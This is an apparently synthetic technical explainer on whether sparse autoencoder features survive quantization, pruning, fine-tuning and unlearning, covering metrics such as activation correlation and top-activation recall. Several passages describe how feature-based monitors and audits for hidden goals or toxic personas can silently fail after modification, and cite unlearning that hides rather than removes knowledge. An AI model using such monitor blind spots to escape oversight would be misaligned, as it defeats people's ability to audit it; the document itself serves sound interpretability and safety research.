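# Evaluating whether sparse autoencoder features are preserved after a model is modified

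## Sparse autoencoders, model changes and what preservation can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or insecure code. People label the features and use them to study a model, monitor it or change its output. But developers usually modify the model, by rounding its weights to save memory, deleting some weights, training it further on new data, or training it to remove specific knowledge. Any of these changes can alter the activity that the SAE takes as input, so a label written for the original model may be wrong for the modified one. To check, researchers have to define what it means for a feature to survive and then measure whether it has.

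### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each token computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called its activations, which each layer updates in turn. Most SAE work takes these activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Changing weights anywhere before the read-out layer (the layer whose activations the SAE takes as input) can therefore shift the vector that reaches the SAE.

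Single numbers in this vector are hard to interpret. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an activation vector $x$ goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

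$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. What remains is the feature's activation; a feature "fires" when this is above zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the firing features, each multiplied by its activation. The full set of features is the dictionary, and it has many more entries than $x$ has numbers. (Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents", to keep them apart from whatever concepts the model really uses. "Feature" here always means the SAE unit.)

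Early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which zeroes only negative scores. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which zeroes any score below a threshold learned separately for each feature. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. TopK can therefore zero a feature because another feature's score rose, whereas with ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends only on its own score.

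Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. ReLU SAEs add a penalty on how strongly features fire, and JumpReLU SAEs add one on how many fire. TopK SAEs need no such penalty because they fix the number of features that fire. In practice, the error never reaches zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with 1 million to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Checks on features will miss any change in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%.

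As a toy example, let $x = (2, 4)$ and take three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. The scores are 2, 4 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. A TopK rule with $k = 1$ keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64, about 3% of the squared length of $x$.

Suppose someone rounds the model's weights and the same token now produces $x = (1.2, 4.2)$. The SAE is frozen, so nobody retrains it for the modified model. The scores become 1.2, 4.2 and 4.08. The diagonal feature's score drops by only 7%, but it is no longer the largest, so the TopK rule zeroes it and the (0, 1) feature fires instead. If every feature had a JumpReLU threshold of 4.3, the diagonal feature would still fire alone in the original model, but no feature would fire in the rounded one.

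### Labels, and what people do with them

After training, a feature is identified only by a number. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look at where the feature activates most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from each feature's top 20 texts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this process is automated. Software collects the strongest examples, sometimes with a few weaker ones, and a second language model describes what they share. The resulting label mostly describes the feature's strongest activations. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all the strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other bridges and tourist sights.

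*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled features in most of the common ways. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance and got models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They applied one SAE of 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. Adding one feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. They proposed auditing features during training as an early warning. All of these uses assume that a labelled feature represents the same thing in both models. The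 steering results are decent evidence of this for the "toxic persona" feature, but not for the other features.

When the assumption fails, the failure tends to go unnoticed. If an operator sets an alarm on a feature for security exploits, and that feature fires more weakly in a quantized copy of the model, the alarm stays off, just as it would for safe traffic. In steering, the operator can always add the feature's direction to the activations, but later layers may now process it differently, so the result may be no effect, garbled text or some other concept. An auditor who looks for hidden goals by checking which features became active can clear a model because the feature that would reveal the goal no longer responds, or suspect a model because a harmless feature has drifted.

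Training a new SAE for every modified model would avoid some of this, but *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) points out that each new SAE brings a new dictionary, which has to be labelled from scratch. This gives people a strong reason to reuse the original SAE. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, notes that researchers usually extract features from full-precision models, while the deployed copies are often compressed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activations, with SAEs or other tools.

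### What each modification does to the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, rounds every weight in an output channel of a weight matrix to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$. Each channel's $s$ is its largest absolute weight divided by the largest integer the format allows (127 for 8 bits, 7 for 4 bits). If the largest weight is 1.4, the 4-bit step is 0.2, so a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.08 becomes 0. At 8 bits, the same two weights become about 0.331 and 0.077. More careful schemes such as GPTQ and AWQ try to reduce the damage from rounding.

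Pruning sets weights to zero and, in its basic form, leaves the others alone. Magnitude pruning removes those with the smallest absolute values. Activation-aware methods also take into account what flows through a weight. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the score that the Wanda method uses,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

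where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the size of the activations arriving at input $j$ over a sample of text. A small weight on a busy input can survive while a larger one on a quiet input goes. Wanda compares weights within each row and needs no retraining. SparseGPT works layer by layer with second-order (Hessian) information and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it deletes, which costs more computation.

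Fine-tuning continues training on new and usually narrow data; Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples per field. It can update all the weights or only a small set of added matrices, as in LoRA. Unlike rounding errors, these updates are meant to change the model's behaviour, so some features should change too, and a perfect preservation score would be odd.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose what is in a "forget" corpus, usually with a second training objective that protects everything else. A feature that survives can be a sign that unlearning failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

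### Three senses of "preserved"

A feature has an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that affects the model's later computation, so saying that a feature is preserved can mean different things.

A feature can be preserved in three senses. First, it can fire on the same inputs. Activation correlation tests this over all tokens, and top-activation recall tests it over the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. Second, the modified model can still represent the concept along the same direction. Comparing a frozen SAE's decoder directions cannot test this, because they are fixed and would match perfectly however the model changed. Researchers usually train a second dictionary on the modified model and look for a feature with a similar direction. Third, the feature can have the same effect on outputs, which researchers can test only by adding or removing the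 feature and examining what the model then produces.

Even in an unmodified model, what makes a feature fire can differ from how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition but promotes words related to war when amplified, a combination that makes sense in phrases like "trade war" or "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored Gemma 2 features on both their inputs and their effects on output, and found that features rarely scored high on both. One feature fires reliably on the word "primary", but steering with it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated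 "school".

A feature used as an alarm must still fire on the same inputs after the model is modified, while a feature used for steering must still have the same effect. A good result on one is weak evidence for the other. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) treats as an open question whether the features that survive pruning geometrically also have more causal effect on outputs.

### Measuring behaviour

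Behavioural preservation means that the two models' outputs agree. Comparisons are cleanest when both models receive the same text, so that at every position $t$ they predict the next token from the same context. We write $p_t$ for the original model's next-token distribution and $q_t$ for the modified model's.

Perplexity scores one model against the actual text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, so lower is better. KL divergence compares the two models directly:

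$$D(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\bigr]$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and people report the average of $D$ over all positions. This average is zero only if the two models' distributions are identical at every position. Token agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports its complement, the flip rate. Task accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly.

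*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls perplexity and accuracy capability metrics, because they measure each model on its own, and KL divergence a distance metric. Token agreement is also a distance metric. For example, in a language with only two words, the original model might give the correct word probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 at two positions, while the modified model gives 0.3 and 0.6. Both models have a perplexity of 2.36 and an accuracy of 50%. But token agreement is zero, because their top choices differ at both positions, and the KL divergence is about 0.19.

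The same cancellation can happen over thousands of tokens. Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, and Dutta and colleagues point out that adding symmetric noise to the log-probabilities leaves that average unchanged, however large the noise. They found that quantization had roughly this effect on Wikipedia text. Accuracy can hide changes in a similar way, because a compressed model gets some questions wrong that the original got right, and others right that the original got wrong. Answers are most likely to change when the original model's top two options were nearly tied. Such near-ties are more common among its wrong answers, which helps explain why the gains can roughly match the losses.

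Distance metrics do not measure whether a change made the model better or worse. Felicio compared two pruned copies of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems. The magnitude-pruned copy had lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the Wanda-pruned copy had gained 4.8.

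## How top-activation recall and activation correlation are computed

Activation correlation and top-activation recall compare two models one feature at a time at the read-out layer, whereas behavioural measures such as perplexity and KL divergence compare the models' outputs. Both feature measures use each feature's activations in the original and modified models over the same tokens. Activation correlation uses all of these activations, while top-activation recall uses only the tokens where the feature activates most strongly in each model.

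### The procedure

The steps below follow Duan's study of quantization, and they work for any other change to the weights.

1. Choose some text and split it into tokens. Duan used 200,000 tokens for Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 500,000 for Gemma 2 2B.
2. Run both models on these tokens and take the activation vector at the read-out layer for every token.
3. Pass both sets of vectors through the same frozen SAE encoder. At token $t$, a given feature now has an activation $x_t$ in the original model and $y_t$ in the modified one.
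4. Leave out features that rarely fire in the original model. Duan kept those that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens.
5. Compute a score for each remaining feature, then summarize the scores, for example by their median or by the share above some cut-off.

As with the behavioural measures, both models must process the same text so that their activations can be compared in pairs. Because the SAE and the layer are also the same, any difference between $x_t$ and $y_t$ must come from the change in weights.

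The Gemma SAE has 16,384 features, so 500,000 tokens produce about 8 billion activations per model. A program can compute both metrics without storing them all. For the correlation, it only needs the number of tokens and five running sums per feature (of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$). For recall, it keeps a short list of the tokens that activate each feature most strongly in each model, and updates the list as it processes more tokens.

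### The two formulas

Activation correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{\mathrm{sd}(x)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

A bar marks an average over all tokens, so $\overline{xy}$ is the average of the products $x_t y_t$, and sd is the standard deviation. The score runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 whenever $y_t$ is a positive multiple of $x_t$ plus a constant. If the feature never fires in the modified model, the formula divides zero by zero. It is sensible to score such a feature as 0, because software that silently drops undefined values would remove the least preserved features and raise the average.

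For top-activation recall, let $S_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the largest $x_t$, and $S'_k$ the $k$ tokens with the largest $y_t$. Then

$$R_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

Both sets have $k$ members, so swapping the two models gives the same score. The name "top-activation recall" is descriptive and not standard. The closest published metric is the top-50 overlap in *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026). It counts how many of a feature's 50 strongest positions are the same across models. An overlap of 32 out of 50 is a recall of 0.64 at $k = 50$.

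People label a feature mostly from the text that activates it most strongly, so top-activation recall tests whether someone labelling the feature from the modified model would have looked at the same text as someone using the original model.

### A ten-token example

Suppose a feature's activations on ten tokens in the original model are 10, 8, 6, 4 and six zeros, and an operator has set an alarm for any activation above 5. The alarm goes off on three tokens. The table shows four possible results of modifying the model.

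| Activations in the modified model | Correlation | Recall at $k=2$ | Alarms (originally 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved: 5, 4, 3, 2, six 0s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reordered: 6, 4, 10, 8, six 0s | 0.77 | 0 | 3 |
| Overfiring: 10, 8, 0, 0, six 7s | −0.03 | 1 | 8 |
| Raised: 16, 14, 12, 10, six 6s | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the reordered version, both lists have a mean of 2.8, the products $x_t y_t$ sum to 184, and the squares in each list sum to 216. Subtracting $10 \times 2.8^2 = 78.4$ from 184 and from 216 gives a correlation of 105.6 / 137.6, or 0.77.

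The halved version gets perfect scores on both measures because neither depends on the scale of the activations, but its alarm is useless. Comparing the feature's average activation in the two models would reveal the problem, as would counting the alarm's hits at the threshold the operator uses. The raised version also gets two perfect scores, but its alarm goes off on every token. A constant shift in the model's activations along the feature's encoder direction could have roughly this effect.

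The reordered version fires on the same four tokens as before, but its top two are different. Correlation stays fairly high, mostly because the feature still doesn't fire on the other six tokens. Whether the recall of 0 matters depends on what the tokens are. If all four mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature's label still fits and recall overstates the damage, because it measures only the overlap in top tokens, regardless of their meaning.

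The overfiring version is the worst for monitoring because six of the eight tokens it flags are ones where the feature used to be inactive. Someone who looks only at the top two examples would find nothing wrong, since recall at a small $k$ doesn't measure activations further down the list. Correlation includes these extra activations and falls to about zero.

### Choices that move the scores

Both scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the value of $k$. At $k = 4$, the reordered version has a recall of 1 because the same four tokens are still on top, while the overfiring version drops to 0.5. At $k = 2$, the overfiring version had the higher recall. A fixed $k$ also covers very different shares of different features' firings. In 200,000 tokens, a feature at Duan's 0.1% minimum fires about 200 times, so its top 50 tokens make up about 25% of its firings.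 For a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, the top 50 make up about 0.25%.

Ties become a problem when $k$ is larger than the number of tokens on which a feature fires. Suppose the example feature dies, so that all ten of its activations in the modified model are zero. A program that breaks ties by position in the text will pick the first two tokens as the "strongest". These happen to be the original top two, so the program reports a recall of 1 for a dead feature. Counting only tokens with a positive activation gives the correct recall of 0. In one of their comparisons, Ognev and colleagues required at least 50 firings in both models. That makes sense when comparing unrelated models, but in a before-and-after check the minimum should apply only to the original model. Otherwise the check will skip every feature that has stopped firing.

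Zeros also affect the correlation. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so most of the pairs in the formula are two zeros, which raise the score. The reordered version has a correlation of 0.77, but this would be −0.6 without the six tokens where both activations are zero, and 0.85 with 990 more such tokens. Adding 990 of these tokens to the overfiring version raises its correlation from −0.03 to 0.52.

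Ognev and colleagues keep all the zeros because tokens on which the feature fires in only one model show a real disagreement, and dropping them would hide it. For the overfiring version, keeping only the tokens on which the feature fires in both models would leave two tokens, with activations of 10 and 8 in both models, and a correlation of 1.

A few very large activations can also largely determine the correlation. Adding an eleventh token with an activation of 100 in both models raises the reordered version's correlation from 0.77 to 0.996. Some language models produce enormous activations at a few positions, but Ognev and colleagues checked that theirs had none at the layers they used.

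A percentage of preserved features means little without the minimum firing rate a feature needed to be counted. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, studied how far one can compress a model's stored activations before the SAE features change, and used the same 0.1% minimum as Duan because correlations for rarer features are unstable. On GPT-2 small, this kept 4,860 features, about 40% of the dictionary. Raising the minimum to 2% left 201 and roughly doubled the share with a match in a dictionary trained from another random seed. The minimum may also exclude the features an auditor cares about most, since a feature for some rare danger will hardly ever fire on ordinary text.

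Using more text of the same kind changes the mean correlation little. For a 6-bit copy of Pythia-70M, Duan's mean correlation was 0.880 on 50,000 tokens and 0.888 on 200,000, and three random samples of 100,000 tokens gave between 0.888 and 0.893. The subject of the text can matter more. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on a tiny story-writing model from different random seeds and compared their activations. The dictionaries were 2.6% further apart on stories about family than on stories about animals, which was a small but statistically clear difference. On three larger models, with ten seeds each, they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

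Suvorikova and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole documents, because tokens from the same document are related. Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in one simulation, but much less often in another where a few rare documents had a large effect. Intervals for features that fire in only a few documents are likely to have the same problem.

The encoder's cut-off also affects these metrics. Yeung measured how much by passing both the original and the compressed activations through one frozen TopK SAE. Under the crudest 4-bit rounding, among the features that lost the most correlation, a median of 84% of the squared error came from tokens on which the feature fired for only one of the two sets of activations. Features whose encoder scores usually lie close to the TopK cut-off should therefore be the most fragile. Yeung used this to predict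 each feature's loss of correlation from its encoder scores on the uncompressed activations and the typical size of the rounding error. For most of the rounding formats, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was between 0.96 and 0.99.

Summarizing the scores as the percentage of features that survive requires a final cut-off. Duan, for example, counts a feature as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9. A stricter or looser cut-off gives a different percentage for the same data.

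### Null baselines

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same pipeline gives when nothing has changed and what it gives for unrelated features. Duan compared Pythia-70M with itself and got a mean correlation of 1.0000. Yeung got exactly 1 on the same test, then shifted one of the two lists by a single token, and the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.38. The shift test can catch a broken pipeline that always reports high agreement, which comparing a model with itself would miss. The shifted score probably stays above zero because neighbouring tokens often activate the same features.

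Lower numerical precision can slightly reduce the no-change score. When Yeung ran GPT-2 in a 16-bit number format (bfloat16) instead of the usual 32 bits, the frozen SAE's mean correlation was 0.998. A drop of 0.002 from a perfect correlation between an original and a modified model could therefore come from the arithmetic alone.

*SharedSAE* has the most complete set of baselines for unrelated features. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature number should represent the same thing in all four. This is a harder case than a frozen SAE on a modified copy of one model, because the four models differ in architecture, vector length and how they split text into tokens.

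The tokens must be aligned before activations are compared, because one model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". A program reads the four token sequences in parallel and adds tokens to whichever covers the least text until all four cover the same stretch. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of that stretch. In 93% of cases, the stretch was one token long in every model.

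For each feature, the researchers computed the correlation over 300,000 of these positions for all six pairs of models and took the median of the six. The overall score is the median across features. When they selected the 128 features that could fire at each position jointly for all four models, the median correlation was 0.90. Part of that score comes from the selection rule, because joint selection makes the same features fire at the same positions in every model. When they selected features separately for each model, as in normal use, the median was 0.785. For SPARC, an earlier method for sharing a dictionary, the same change reduced the median from 0.94 to 0.

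| Comparison | Median correlation | Median top-50 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, models choose jointly | 0.90 | 33.5 |
| Shared features, each model chooses alone | 0.785 | 31.5 |
| Two SAEs of one model, different seeds, best match | 0.77 | – |
| Separate SAEs of different models, best match | 0.44 | 13.5 |
| Raw activation dimensions, best match | 0.14 | – |
| Random pairing of equally common features | about 0 | 0 |

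The 0.44 for separate SAEs is, if anything, high, because each feature is matched with its best partner in the other dictionary, even if several features share a partner. For the random pairings, the researchers shuffled features only among others with a similar firing frequency, since two common features coincide by chance more often than two rare ones. They did this 100 times, and the real pairings scored higher than every shuffle.

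The shuffles also showed that high scores on two of the measures are weaker evidence than they seem. Ognev and colleagues scored how evenly the four models use a feature, on two scales where 4 means perfectly even. The shared dictionary scored 3.88 and 3.90, but random pairings scored 3.65 and 3.43. For correlation and top-50 overlap, the chance level is close to zero, so high scores are much stronger evidence.

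The 0.785 is open to the objection that training rewarded agreement between the models, since each model's features had to help reconstruct the other models' activations. In an earlier and smaller run, removing this requirement lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the number of top-50 positions that all four models shared, from 20 to 10. This objection doesn't apply to high scores from a frozen SAE, which isn't trained to agree with the modified model. Those scores can also be higher, because the feature is the same unit on both sides and needs no matching. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore very good for a feature shared by Qwen and Gemma, but it indicates a noticeable change for a feature in a lightly quantized copy of the same model.

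### Related measures

Firing-set overlap is the number of tokens on which a feature fires in both models, divided by the number on which it fires in at least one. In the ten-token example, the overlap is 1 for the halved and reordered versions, 0.2 for the overfiring version and 0.4 for the raised version. It therefore detects the change in the raised version, where correlation and recall are both perfect, but it doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires.

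One can also count overlap per token instead of per feature. When 128 features were selected separately for each of the four models in *SharedSAE* at a position, an average of 59 were common to all four, against about 3 under random pairing. Those 59 alone reconstructed 72.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 80.3% for all 128.

Another per-token measure is the cosine between the two models' feature vectors, which list all feature activations at one token. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that this cosine fell as low as 0.557 during fine-tuning, while the cosine between the raw activation vectors stayed above 0.960. The toy example from the previous section shows how such a gap can arise. Rounding moved the activation vector from (2, 4) to (1.2, 4.2), and the cosine between those vectors is 0.98. But the TopK rule switched from the diagonal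 feature to the (0, 1) feature, so the two feature vectors share no active features and their cosine is 0. A low cosine alone does not show whether many features changed a little or a few strong ones switched.

Decoder cosine compares the decoder directions of two features. It needs no text, so it takes little compute. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask used it to find which features of a larger SAE already exist in a smaller one. They preferred decoder directions to encoder directions because training shapes the encoder partly to avoid interference from other features, whereas the decoder direction determines a feature's downstream effect. Two features for the word "with" had a cosine of 0.99, while a feature for "make sure" had no match above 0.352. Among similar features, decoder cosine correlated closely with a measure of how often they fire together. They separated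 old features from new ones at a cosine of 0.7, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

### How decoder, activation and causal similarity are related

Suvorikova and colleagues put the comparison of directions, the comparison of activations and the comparison of effects into one framework. They take two SAEs trained at the same layer of one model. Feature $j$ of the first SAE has activation $h_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, and feature $k$ of the second has $h_k$ and $d_k$. Decoder similarity is the cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$. Activation similarity is

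$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}},$$

where $E$ is the average over tokens. This is the correlation formula without the step of subtracting the means. In the ten-token example it gives 0.85 instead of 0.77 for the reordered version and 0.52 instead of −0.03 for the overfiring one. These are also the values that the ordinary correlation approached when the text had 990 more silent tokens, so for rare features in long texts the two versions nearly coincide.

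Causal similarity uses the same formula as $\rho$, but replaces a feature's activations with the effects of removing the feature. The effect $e_j$ is the change in the model's output (for example, in its scores for possible next tokens) when the feature's contribution $h_j d_j$ is removed from the activation vector.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose the activation vector is always some multiple of (1, 1), and both SAEs have a feature for (1, 0) and a feature for (0, 1). All four features then fire on the same tokens with the same strength, so the (1, 0) feature of one SAE and the (0, 1) feature of the other have an activation similarity of 1 but a decoder similarity of 0. In the opposite case, a second SAE splits one feature into two with the same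 direction, each firing on a different half of the text. These two features have a decoder similarity of 1 but never fire together. Bussmann and Leask found that the two measures agree for similar features, but this agreement is not guaranteed.

One-to-one comparison can also miss features that have split. If a feature splits into two halves with equal total squared activation, its activation similarity to each half is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. A cut-off of 0.9 would count the feature as lost, even though the two halves together reproduce it exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues deal with this by giving each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total mean squared activation, and distributing that weight over the features of the other dictionary. Each unit of weight moved between two features adds a penalty of $2(1-\rho)$, and an algorithm looks for a plan with a low total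 penalty, including a small extra term that keeps the plan spread out. The resulting plan gives the fraction of each feature's weight assigned to each feature in the other dictionary.

In the story-writing model, for example, two SAEs each had a feature with the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature covered nearly everything the first did and much more. Weak features also matter for the total cost. In larger models, the features that together held only 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost.

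Activation similarity does put a limit on causal similarity, at least approximately. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's output for a small change in the activation vector, and suppose that $J$ is the same at every token. Then

$$s_{\text{causal}} \approx \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

Since a cosine is never above 1, two features with an activation similarity of 0.6 have a causal similarity of at most 0.6. A high activation similarity does not guarantee a high causal similarity. For example, if $\rho = 0.95$ and the cosine between the transformed directions is 0.5, causal similarity is about 0.48. In a real language model, $J$ varies from token to token, so the limit applies to a version of $\rho$ that gives more weight to tokens where the features have a larger effect on the output. The approximation also gets worse as the removed contributions get larger.

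In experiments on GPT-2, Yeung retrained SAEs on slightly altered or compressed activations and paired each original feature with its best match by correlation. For 300 features, Yeung removed the original and its match separately, on the tokens where the original fired most strongly, and compared how each removal changed the next-token probabilities. Over 1,800 pairs, the rank correlation between activation correlation and similarity of effect was 0.77. But among pairs with an activation correlation above 0.9, the share with nearly the same effect ranged from 94.5%, when the activations had barely changed, to 46.8% for the crudest 4-bit rounding. Pairs above 0.9 also shared 64% to 85% of their top 50 activating contexts, while pairs below 0.5 shared 20% to 27%. The two measures therefore usually agree about which features are poorly preserved, but they are far from interchangeable.

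The shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues has a similar gap. They scored its features on how well they detect a concept and steer towards it. Across models, the detection scores correlated at only 0.52 and the steering scores at only 0.48, even though the median activation correlation was 0.785.

With a frozen SAE, there is one dictionary and two models, but the same algebra applies. The direction $d_j$ is identical on both sides, while the modified model has its own matrix $J'$. The formula becomes

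$$s_{\text{causal}} \approx \rho(x, y) \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J' d_j),$$

where $\rho(x, y)$ compares the feature's activations in the two models. Activation correlation and top-activation recall both concern the first factor. The second depends on the layers after the read-out layer, which neither measure involves. If someone fine-tunes only those later layers, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are equal at every token and both scores are exactly 1 for every feature that fires, however much the model's behaviour has changed.

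## Why preserved features and preserved behaviour can come apart

A modified model can behave differently even if it keeps every feature, and it can lose features without any change in behaviour. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues surveyed ways of comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) and concluded that measures of internal activations need not correlate with measures of outputs. Small examples are enough to show why this happens with a frozen SAE.

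### Same features, different outputs

In its last step, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Suppose someone swaps the rows for "yes" and "no". Wherever the original model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the modified model gives "no" a probability of 0.9. But an SAE at any layer receives the same vectors as before, so every feature that fires has a correlation and a recall of 1.

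The same is true of any other change after the read-out layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) make this point about neural networks in general in *Not all solutions are created equal*. SAEs at several layers would catch many such changes. According to Klabunde and colleagues, when two models' outputs differ, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. The swapped rows are one such exception.

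All this applies to fixed text: if each model writes its own continuation, the features soon differ because the inputs do.

A change before the read-out layer can also go unnoticed. In the toy SAE from the first section, the activation vector was (2, 4), and the TopK rule kept only the diagonal feature, with an activation of 4.4 and a reconstruction of (2.64, 3.52). Suppose a modification moves the vector to (3.28, 3.04). The three scores become 3.28, 3.04 and 4.4, so the same feature fires with the same activation. The squared error also stays at 0.64, because the new vector is as far from the reconstruction as the old one, on the opposite side. Later layers nevertheless receive a different vector.

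With real SAEs, the residual stream can shift in many directions without changing any feature's activation. Only a few hundred features fire on a typical token, while the residual stream of a model like Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. A shift orthogonal to the encoder directions of all the firing features leaves their activations unchanged, and the silent features stay at zero unless the shift pushes one over its threshold.

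Unchanged features guarantee unchanged outputs under stricter conditions. The activation vector is $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $e$ is the error. If every feature has the same activation as before, the frozen decoder produces the same $\hat{x}$. If $e$ is also the same vector (and not just the same length), then $x$ is the same. If this is true at every token, and all weights after the read-out layer are unchanged, the outputs on that text are identical. Every token matters because attention in later layers draws on earlier tokens. The SAE also has to be on the residual stream, since an SAE on the output of a single attention block would miss whatever reaches later layers by other routes.

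*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) has a corollary that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every deterministic task. The corollary concerns the information a representation preserves, and so what could be computed from it. It doesn't guarantee that a particular model's later layers still compute the same thing.

### Different features, same outputs

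Behaviour can also be preserved when a feature is not. Suppose a model's activation vector has two numbers, later layers use only the first, and an SAE has one feature for each. Over four tokens, the second feature's activations are 0, 5, 0 and 4 in the original model, and 4, 0, 5 and 0 in the modified one. Its correlation is −0.98 and its recall at $k = 2$ is 0, so its label no longer describes when it activates. But the first number hasn't changed, so the outputs are identical at every token. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction "causally disconnected" because it can vary with the input, but changing it has no effect on the model's predictions.

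SAE training does not screen out features the model doesn't use, because it rewards good reconstruction of the activations regardless of their effect on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave this as their reason for training SAEs to reproduce the model's outputs instead.

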